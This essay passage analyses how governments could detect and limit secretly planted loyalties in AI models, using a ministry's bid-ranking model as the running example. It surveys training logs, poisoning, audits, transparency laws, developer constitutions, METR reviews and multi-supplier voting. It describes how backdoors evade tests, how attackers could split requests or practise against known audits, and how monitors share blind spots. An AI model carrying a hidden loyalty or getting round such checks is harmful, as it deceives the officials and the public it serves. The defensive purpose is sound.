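The most dangerous threat is a developer who controls both the training run and its record. Such a developer could train an honest model, log every step, and then give the ministry a different model. Comparing the final hash in the log with the hash of the delivered file would expose the swap. The developer would be less likely to be caught if it tampered with the data before logging began, because every later hash would be genuine. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the log to start much earlier and to record each document's source and date, each filter applied to it, and, for artificial data,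 which model wrote it. They also suggest adding known bad examples to the data to confirm that the filters still catch them.

A company executive may be able to overrule all of this, so some of the checking has to happen outside the company. The easiest addition is for the supplier to send its latest hash every hour to three independent witnesses, such as a court, an opposition party and a foreign university. The witnesses would learn nothing useful about the data from the hashes, but they would all notice if the supplier later rewrote the log. They couldn't detect anything that was never logged, such as an extra dataset on a private disk. Someone would have to repeat the training to find that.

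Liu and Sharma try to replace the independent observer with a program that runs on the developer's own machines. They assume that the developer, who otherwise has full control of those machines, can't forge, copy or modify the scrambled code that signs the record. This assumption seems reasonable for their stated purpose of helping machine-learning researchers trust one another's published results. The program is a much weaker safeguard against a company or government agency that stands to gain control of a country and can put hundreds of engineers to work on the code.

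Armies and companies also have good reasons not to publish their data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a form of confidential inspection. The developer gives the inspector only hashes. The data and checkpoints go to a group of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. These computers confirm that the files match the hashes, run the inspector's tests and release only the result. An army could let inspectors from several parties check its command system this way without showing them its war plans. The hard part is finding computers that both sides trust, and the people who choose the computers should not answer to the general whose loyalty is in question.

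Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not track all their training data securely by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, Forethought expects them to settle for the middle level of security, which doesn't include such tracking. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 makes this weaker security look more likely than it did in January.

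### What perfect records leave open

Suppose independent engineers have repeated each step of the training, all the hashes match and nobody has altered the model since. The ministry then has proof of what the supplier did, but it still doesn't know what disposition the training produced.

The simplest example is the bid-ranker that learned from decades of past awards. Its records would accurately list the awards, the training code and the final weights, and would show no tampering because none occurred, yet the model would still favour faction X's firms. An auditor can be certain which documents the model learned from, but would still have to work out, or test, what it learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of their run doesn't remove bias from the model, but they go too far in adding that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

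Training records make a secret loyalty much easier to find. Auditors can search the training data for a cause of the model's behavior, and doing so was decisive for the teams in Anthropic's auditing game. An AI reader can also pick out blatant examples in the data, as Lamerton and Roger found. Records also help after a loyalty is discovered. With a log kept before outside witnesses, investigators could probably have determined within days whether Grok 4's deference to Musk was planted or accidental, and an employee who knew about the log would have had a strong reason not to plant such a loyalty.

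Accurate records can also document a partisan decision. An entry might show that a deputy minister told the supplier to prefer faction X in near-ties, two officials approved the instruction, and the supplier added 5,000 training examples to teach the model that preference, all with valid signatures. An auditor who asked only whether the records were complete and genuine would have to pass the system. The losing firms could use the same entry to win their case if someone outside faction X is allowed to read it.

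## What do laws and developers' own rules require about hidden loyalties?

Whether anyone outside faction X may read such an entry depends on the law and on what the supplier has promised. The main AI transparency laws don't require a developer to state whom its model serves, but they do require it to publish or report other information, which might indirectly reveal a hidden principal.

### Europe's training summary and code of practice

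The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers use a Commission template to name large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and list the web domains they copied most from, usually the top 10% by volume. This mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. The 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor would make up less than one part in 20 million of a 10-trillion-token dataset. A developer could honestly leave them out of the summary, and might not even know they were there.

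A ministry would learn even less about its bid-ranker from the summary. If the supplier adapted another company's model, the Commission's guidelines generally make the supplier responsible for a summary only when the adaptation used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training a model to rank bids takes far less, so the published summary would cover the original model and omit the examples most likely to contain the faction's preference. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as assisting judges or deciding who gets welfare benefits, but its list of those uses doesn't include ranking bids for public contracts. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

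For the most powerful models, the Commission's voluntary code of practice (2025) is more promising. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to tell the AI Office, the Commission's regulator, how they intend a model to behave. Their report includes the system prompt, so the office could see an instruction like the one that protected Musk and Trump in February 2025. Signatories also agree to check training data for signs of tampering, as a precaution against insiders.

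However, the code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A secret loyalty fits none of them neatly. For example, a model that secretly obeys a general isn't clearly a case of loss of control, because a person still controls it, even if it is the wrong person. Signatories also send their full reports to the AI Office, not to the public.

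### California's two laws

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, how it serves the system's intended purpose and how they modified it. The law also covers firms that retrain somebody else's model. A supplier that had added 5,000 examples to favour faction X would have to lie publicly about their purpose to keep the secret, which would give a rival or a prosecutor a specific statement to disprove. But the law applies to systems offered to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a tool that only officials use. It also exempts defence and national security systems that are available only to federal bodies.

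SB 53, which took effect the same day, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition would not include a bid-ranker misdirecting a hundred road contracts.

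Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. That could cover a loyalty planted by a foreign spy, because the developer is among those deceived. If the chief executive ordered the loyalty, the company could argue that it had nothing to report because the model was deceiving others, not the developer.

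The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful against an executive, given that a leaked document exposed Crypto AG. But they mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who happened to find the faction's training examples might not be protected.

A state can enforce a company's framework only if the framework contains binding provisions. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises for having no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The gap matters because a secretly loyal model used only inside the company could still help to build the next model.

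### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which would at least give officials a chance to ask whom the model serves. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, seems the most likely to expose a hidden loyalty, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. Their success would depend on whether they could see training data and logs as well as the finished model.

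The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' *unintended* actions against third parties. This might help a firm that lost contracts because an intruder had tampered with the bid-ranker. If the developer had planted the loyalty on purpose, the firm would probably have to rely on some other law.

All three bills would give the information to the executive branch. That works if the hidden principal is a foreign state or the head of an AI company, but if it is the president, the regulator would work for the person under suspicion. This is a good reason to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

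### What developers have promised

Developers' own documents address hidden loyalties more directly. Davidson and colleagues recommended that these documents include rules against helping with coups, and that models doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties. The table compares four companies' published documents from 2025 and January 2026 with these recommendations.

| Document | Hidden aims | Favouring the developer | Seizing power |
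|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Claude should not pursue hidden agendas | Beyond avoiding harm to the company, Anthropic's interests get no special weight in Claude's advice | Claude should refuse to help anyone do so illegitimately, including Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own | The model must not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal | OpenAI rules out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life |
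| xAI's published system prompts for Grok | No general rule | Since July 2025, Grok's answers should not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | No specific rule |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Covers models that might undermine human control | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Among developers' own rules, Anthropic's constitution is the most explicit. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether people are acting openly. Faction X's arrangement would fail all three tests.

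The constitution also says that if someone at Anthropic attempts unauthorised training, Claude should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving or sabotaging anyone. This could obstruct a rogue engineer who needed Claude's help, which is increasingly hard to avoid. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers were already using an unreleased model to generate training data in August.

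It protects less well against a chief executive who goes through official channels, because the training would then be authorised. Claude would have to recognise the order as an illegitimate bid for power. Once training has installed a loyalty, it may also have replaced the values that would have led the model to object. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so a government that buys a specialised model can't assume the same rules apply.

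All these rules express intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic intends for Claude's values and behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledged on publishing it that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules against favouring the developer, yet Finke and Casper measured a small bias towards the developer in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none in Google's. Some of the tested models may be older than the rules, so this doesn't prove that the rules fail. But a ministry would have learned more about favouritism from the measurements than from the documents.

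The documents also give outsiders little to enforce. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls Anthropic's constitution an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that its constitutional language risks obscuring who holds the power to shape the model. Their objection has merit, because a national constitution limits the people who govern and courts can enforce those limits, whereas Anthropic wrote this one, trains the model on it and can amend it.

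xAI's prompts are easier to check in one respect, because a reader can see exactly what the company says it has told the model. But that reader has to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and a prompt reveals nothing about a loyalty in the weights.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can test a company's assurances if the company gives them access. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which SiliconANGLE attributes to recent security incidents involving those models. The report gives at most one page to the argument about deliberately engineered misalignment, which would cover a planted loyalty, and about nine to the argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

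*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that section. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

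The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that relied on the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

The review offers little reassurance about secret loyalties. Reviewers can find weak arguments in a company's account of itself, but they can't find a dataset it leaves out. The bid-ranker's limited ability is also a poor safeguard, because favouring one firm in a near-tie takes no exceptional skill.

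Outside criticism can still change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version in response.

Anthropic had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before it announced wider access for METR on 15 October 2026. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

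Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

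METR, which had this access, also disagreed with Anthropic on a point of substance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, while Anthropic had judged that they had not. Readers can't fully weigh the disagreement without the redacted evidence and have to decide whom to trust, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

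Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some scrutiny, joining Anthropic in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined misaligned agents inside the companies, not hidden loyalties.

Reviewers also need a claim precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Instead of a judgement such as "the risk is low", a company could make a claim that a reviewer could show to be false, such as "swapping the names of two bidders changes the winner in fewer than 1% of our test tenders".

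### What human officials have to disclose

Governments have long demanded more than this from people. A new US federal employee swears an oath to support the Constitution "without any mental reservation or purpose of evasion", which is nearly a promise to have no secret loyalty. An oath doesn't stop a determined liar, but a person who breaks it risks dismissal and disgrace, while an AI system that ranks bids could recite the same words and face neither.

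Officials also have to disclose their interests. Senior US officials file public reports of their assets, income and debts, and it is a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. EU procurement law requires authorities to prevent and remedy conflicts of interest among their own staff and the staff of any outside service that helps run a tender. A consultant who ranked bids while secretly working for faction X would plainly fall under this rule. A model that did the same, as in the running example, is not a member of staff and owns no shares. The authority could still investigate the model's suppliers, but they may have no interest to declare if a third party planted the loyalty.

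The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 generally requires people and organisations that do political work in the United States at a foreign principal's request or direction to register with the Justice Department. They must also report their contracts and payments and label the material they distribute. A model is not a person under the Act, but a company that slanted its model at a foreign government's request might have to register. However, registration relies on the company to disclose the relationship it is trying to hide. The Act doesn't require anyone to register as the agent of a domestic faction.

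Private law generally allows agents to hide their principals, the people or companies they represent. In the 1960s, Disney bought land in Florida through agents who didn't reveal whom they represented, so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices. Under the usual American rule, such a contract binds both the hidden principal and the agent, so the seller has someone to sue. The seller can cancel the contract if the agent falsely denies acting for anyone and knows that the seller would have refused to deal with the real buyer.

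But Disney's agents worked only for Disney and owed the sellers no loyalty. The bid-ranker acts openly for the ministry and secretly for the faction, and the law is much harsher on an agent who serves two principals. A procurement officer who did this could forfeit their pay, owe the ministry damages and, if there was a bribe, go to prison. A model has no pay, property or liberty to lose, so the ministry would have to pursue whoever planted the loyalty or failed to prevent it. If a foreign intelligence service planted it, the supplier might reasonably claim to be a victim too.

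## What can a government do while it cannot be sure whom a model serves?

A lawsuit comes only after the damage, and a ministry has to keep awarding contracts in the meantime. The ministry can't prove that the model that ranks its bids has no secret loyalty, but it can make one harder to plant, less useful to the principal and more likely to be discovered.

### Is a planted loyalty easier to counter than an accidental goal?

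A planted loyalty has a culprit, unlike an accidental goal, so there is a good case that it is easier to counter. But each part of that case has a serious objection.

Interfering with training may leave a recognisable signature, as it did in Anthropic's auditing game. Defenders can also plant secret loyalties in their own models and look for what those models have in common. But an attacker can practise evading known tests. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that attackers could do this on computers outside the company, and could alter the weights in ways that ordinary training never would. A signature learned from past attacks will therefore mostly catch attackers who reuse an old method.

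Defenders can also monitor what people ask AI systems to do. Once AI does most of the research, an attacker's orders will probably be in ordinary language, which is easier to check than the work of a system more capable than the person checking it. However, a chief executive may control the logs of these requests or have access to a system that keeps none. A patient attacker could also split the job into requests that each look like normal research. While people still do much of the training work, an engineer can also tamper with the data by hand, without instructing an AI.

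Models from different companies are also unlikely to share a secret loyalty, because a principal who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals'. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, could affect them all, since the companies train their models in similar ways. However, one company may pull so far ahead that no rival can check its work. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single national AI project would also leave no rival able to do so. The project would understand secret loyalties far better than any outside auditor, and the AI systems it used for its own audits might be disloyal as well. Even so, Davidson says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that a very carefully designed central project could be safer than today's lightly constrained companies, though several regulated projects would be safer still.

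Governments can identify and punish attackers, which may deter others. Let *p* be the chance of catching an attacker in time, *L* what the attacker would then lose, and *G* what the attacker would gain by succeeding. An attacker who simply weighs the two will hold back if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

A procurement clerk who stands to gain half as much as they could lose is deterred once *p* exceeds one third. A general who values control of the country at 20 times the possible loss is deterred only when *p* exceeds 95%. The general also has to be caught before the coup succeeds, because nobody will prosecute them afterward. Foreign intelligence officers are also hard to prosecute. An insider might try to escape blame by claiming that the training data had been contaminated with conversations from a research model that was deliberately given a secret loyalty. The essay on schemer motivations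 argues that this excuse probably wouldn't survive an investigation.

A ministry can raise *p* cheaply by keeping a sealed copy of every version of the bid-ranker it has used. Davidson told AXRP that a company might hesitate to plant a loyalty because someone could run a new kind of test on stored weights five years later. A supplier that keeps the weights on its own servers could prevent such a test by refusing to hand them over.

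Finally, defenders can list the people or organizations a model might plausibly serve in secret, but they can't list every condition that could trigger its loyalty, as the discussion of black-box audits showed. The model might also be serving the people who write the list.

Even if planted loyalties are easier to counter than accidental goals, they may arrive sooner and leave defenders less time to prepare. Davidson strongly expects them to become feasible before models can scheme successfully on their own. An attacker could use a million AI systems to work out how to pass each test, then train the model to do it. A model with an accidental goal would have to work this out by itself and get it right the first time.

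### Buying from three suppliers

If models from different companies have different loyalties, a government can use one company's model to check another's. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that it could buy jointly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Davidson imagines a military version, in which one company's system operates a robot and another's can shut it down.

Suppose the ministry buys three bid-rankers and lets them vote, and each has a 5% chance of secretly serving faction X. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least two of them serve X is

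3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

This is about a seventh of the risk from a single model. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that some common cause has made all three loyal to X. The probability becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 2.7%.

With these illustrative inputs, a small common cause accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining risk. Buying more models would hardly reduce that risk, since the chance of a disloyal majority would still be 2.1% with five suppliers. A ministry that already has three suppliers would do better to spend its money on finding out what they have in common.

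Voting is also less effective in near-ties than these figures suggest. Suppose only one of the three models is disloyal and picks X's firm in 60% of near-ties, while the two honest models each pick it half the time, independently of each other. The honest models disagree in half of these contests, and the disloyal model then decides the result. X's firm wins 55% of near-ties, so voting only halves the bias. If the honest models agreed with each other 80% of the time, X's firm would win 52%.

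Comparing the three models' records may be more useful than counting their votes. The ministry can judge each model against the other two, a rough baseline that it lacks when it buys only one. If one model ranks X's firms first in 60% of near-ties and the others do so in 50%, the ministry knows which supplier to question. If all three do so in 60%, X's firms may write better bids, or the models may share a bias.

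Using three models instead of one costs more than the two extra licences, because officials also have to investigate disagreements, and honest models often disagree about close bids. If three honest models chose independently between two closely matched bids, and each was equally likely to pick either, they would disagree in three-quarters of cases, and officials who investigated every disagreement would have to look into all of those.

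### What could corrupt all three?

Language models from different companies are not fully independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although nobody had publicly stated any direct connection between them.

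Shared errors can make a vote worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from different companies can share errors they are confident about, though its comparison covered only 46 questions.

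This is evidence about mistakes. Planted loyalties needn't follow the same pattern, since an attacker still has to reach each model, but accidental ones probably would, so cross-checking is a better defence against planted loyalties than accidental ones. If the ministry gives all three suppliers the same decades of past awards to train on, all three models may favour X's firms, and officials would take their agreement as reassurance.

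A saboteur could still reach several models at once through something they share:

- **Public text.** Companies collect much of the same material from the internet, so one set of poisoned documents could end up in all their models.
- **Data suppliers.** Several developers may buy training examples from the same firm. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, and say that these firms still lack good ways to prove their data is clean.
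- **Another model's output.** A supplier may train its model on answers from a rival's. Banerjee and Aarne note that hidden traits pass through innocuous-looking data only when both models descend from the same base model, which offers some protection. Examples that visibly favour X could still teach the preference to any model.
- **The base model.** Two suppliers may have adapted the same original model and sold it under different names.
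- **The customer.** A deputy minister could give all three suppliers the same slanted examples.

The ministry can require each supplier to disclose its base model, its data suppliers and any use of other models' output, and then choose the three suppliers that overlap least. It might have to give up the best product, and suppliers may regard some of this information as a trade secret. These steps would not protect against the deputy minister, so someone outside the ministry should approve the examples.

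### Safeguards that don't depend on detecting the loyalty

Suppliers and governments can also organise their work so that no single person can plant a loyalty or make full use of one. Each safeguard below has a drawback, and there is someone who could defeat it.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Several people approve each change to training data, code or weights | Slower research | Approvers who collude, or a manager who appoints all of them |
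| Access limits that also bind executives | Slower repairs in an emergency | An executive who can rewrite the limits |
| A monitor from a different supplier | A second contract, and false alarms to investigate | Anyone who can influence both suppliers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Time spent on mistaken or malicious reports | A company that needs very few human staff |
| Human authority over decisions that are hard to reverse | Delay, and staff who keep up the necessary skills | Officials who approve whatever the system recommends, or a leader who dismisses those who don't |

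Approval by several people works better if they do different jobs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that one team should write the description of how the model ought to behave, another should turn it into training data, and a third should train the model. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the testers should be separate too. The team that shapes a model's character could add an unreported stage at the end of training, and if it can also read the testers' code, it can teach the model to pass the tests. But Banerjee and Aarne point out, in the case of data filters, that separating teams makes the work less productive and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole process.

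Since executives can override ordinary access limits, at least one approval has to come from somebody they can't dismiss. The contract for the bid-ranker could require an auditor who works for neither the supplier nor the ministry to sign off on any change to the delivered model. Davidson and colleagues observe that a government can't alter a supplier's terms of service by itself, so rules written into a contract are fairly durable. Companies may resist keeping detailed logs, partly because a court could demand them as evidence.

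A powerful leader might still remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues argue that the safeguards would prevent many coups anyway, because some people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This seems right for a company executive, who would have to dismantle the controls in front of colleagues. It is less convincing for a head of government during a war, when officials may accept almost any emergency measure. Safeguards that barely slow anyone down are the most likely to survive, since a leader has less of an excuse to remove them.

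A monitor should come from a different company than the model it checks, even if nobody is disloyal. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company. The graders had made some of the same mistakes, so they marked those wrong answers as correct. A ministry that bought its monitor from the company that made its bid-ranking model might get similarly lenient monitoring.

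Whistleblowing depends on enough people knowing the secret. Davidson thinks a company that told its whole staff about a planned coup would soon be exposed. Crypto AG's secret lasted partly because so few people in the Swiss intelligence service knew who owned the company. Staff need protection from retaliation and a way to report that doesn't go through the person they suspect. Whistleblowing also requires human staff, so Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control the stages of AI development even after AI could do all the work. This would mean paying people whose involvement slows development.

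Human authority matters most where a mistake would be hard to undo. For a 20-year hospital contract, a panel could judge the bids before seeing the model's ranking. The ministry should also be able to suspend the model without the supplier's consent, but this is realistic only if some officials can still rank bids themselves. The ministry could decide close contests by drawing lots. Someone other than the model would have to decide which contests were close, because a disloyal model could give the bidder it secretly serves an extra point so that it won without a lottery.

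An army has more at stake. Davidson and colleagues propose either giving many officers command of a small group of autonomous weapons each, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Either method would slow the army down in a war.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects to building military AI that always obeys the law, because the law is sometimes unclear and breaking it has sometimes turned out well, as when the American colonies left Britain. Davidson agrees that a government that automates its army will decide in advance, perhaps unintentionally, which side the army takes in a constitutional crisis. Keeping people in command leaves that decision open, which could turn out well or badly.

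### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

Published estimates cover much larger events than a biased bid-ranker. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guesses that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with around 2% from existing political trends alone. The 10% includes coups by a president whose AI systems are openly obedient and by a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI, so the figure for secret loyalties, which Davidson doesn't give separately, would have to be lower.

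Davidson told AXRP that the 10% was "very made up". Davidson started with developments that seemed fairly likely, such as a handful of companies building superintelligent AI with few effective checks on their leaders. The two less likely steps were that somebody in power decides to do something as extreme as planting a loyalty, and that the plan works. At 40% each, the two steps give 16%, which Davidson treated as being in the region of 10%. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a head of state could attempt a coup. The result is very sensitive to these guesses, since the total would be 9% if each step had a 30% chance and 25% if each had a 50% chance.

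Past coups don't narrow the range much. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few happened in mature democracies and none involved an AI workforce.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert surveyed sees roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. If the eight countries' chances were equal and independent, that would be about 12% for each. This looks close to Davidson's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because a country can become authoritarian without a coup and the experts were assuming rapid progress. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI wiping out humanity, and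 the same applies to the odds of these political outcomes.

There are good reasons to think the risk from secret loyalties in particular is lower. Davidson says today's models are too unreliable for anyone to be confident of hiding a loyalty in them. A future army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and a company would have to make enough of them loyal to it while military contractors reviewed the designs. Davidson doesn't know whether that is possible.

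Others might accept that the risk is real but think effort is better spent on accidental misalignment. A dictator with loyal AI would at least be human, and might leave more of what people value intact than an AI that had taken power for itself. The essay on schemer motivations cites a reply by Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, that preventing secret loyalties may also prevent some AI takeovers, since fewer attackers would hand power to an AI they wrongly believed to be loyal.

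Ordinary bribery may well be a bigger danger to a procurement ministry than a secretly disloyal model. If there is a 5% chance that the ministry's bid-ranker diverts nine contracts a year, the expected loss is about half a contract a year, and because the competing bids are nearly tied, the public still gets a road that is roughly as good. That risk would hardly justify buying three systems, but it would justify keeping old versions and swapping the bidders' names on some test bids. A 5% chance of disloyalty would be far too high for a system that commands troops, because the government might not get a chance to correct the mistake.
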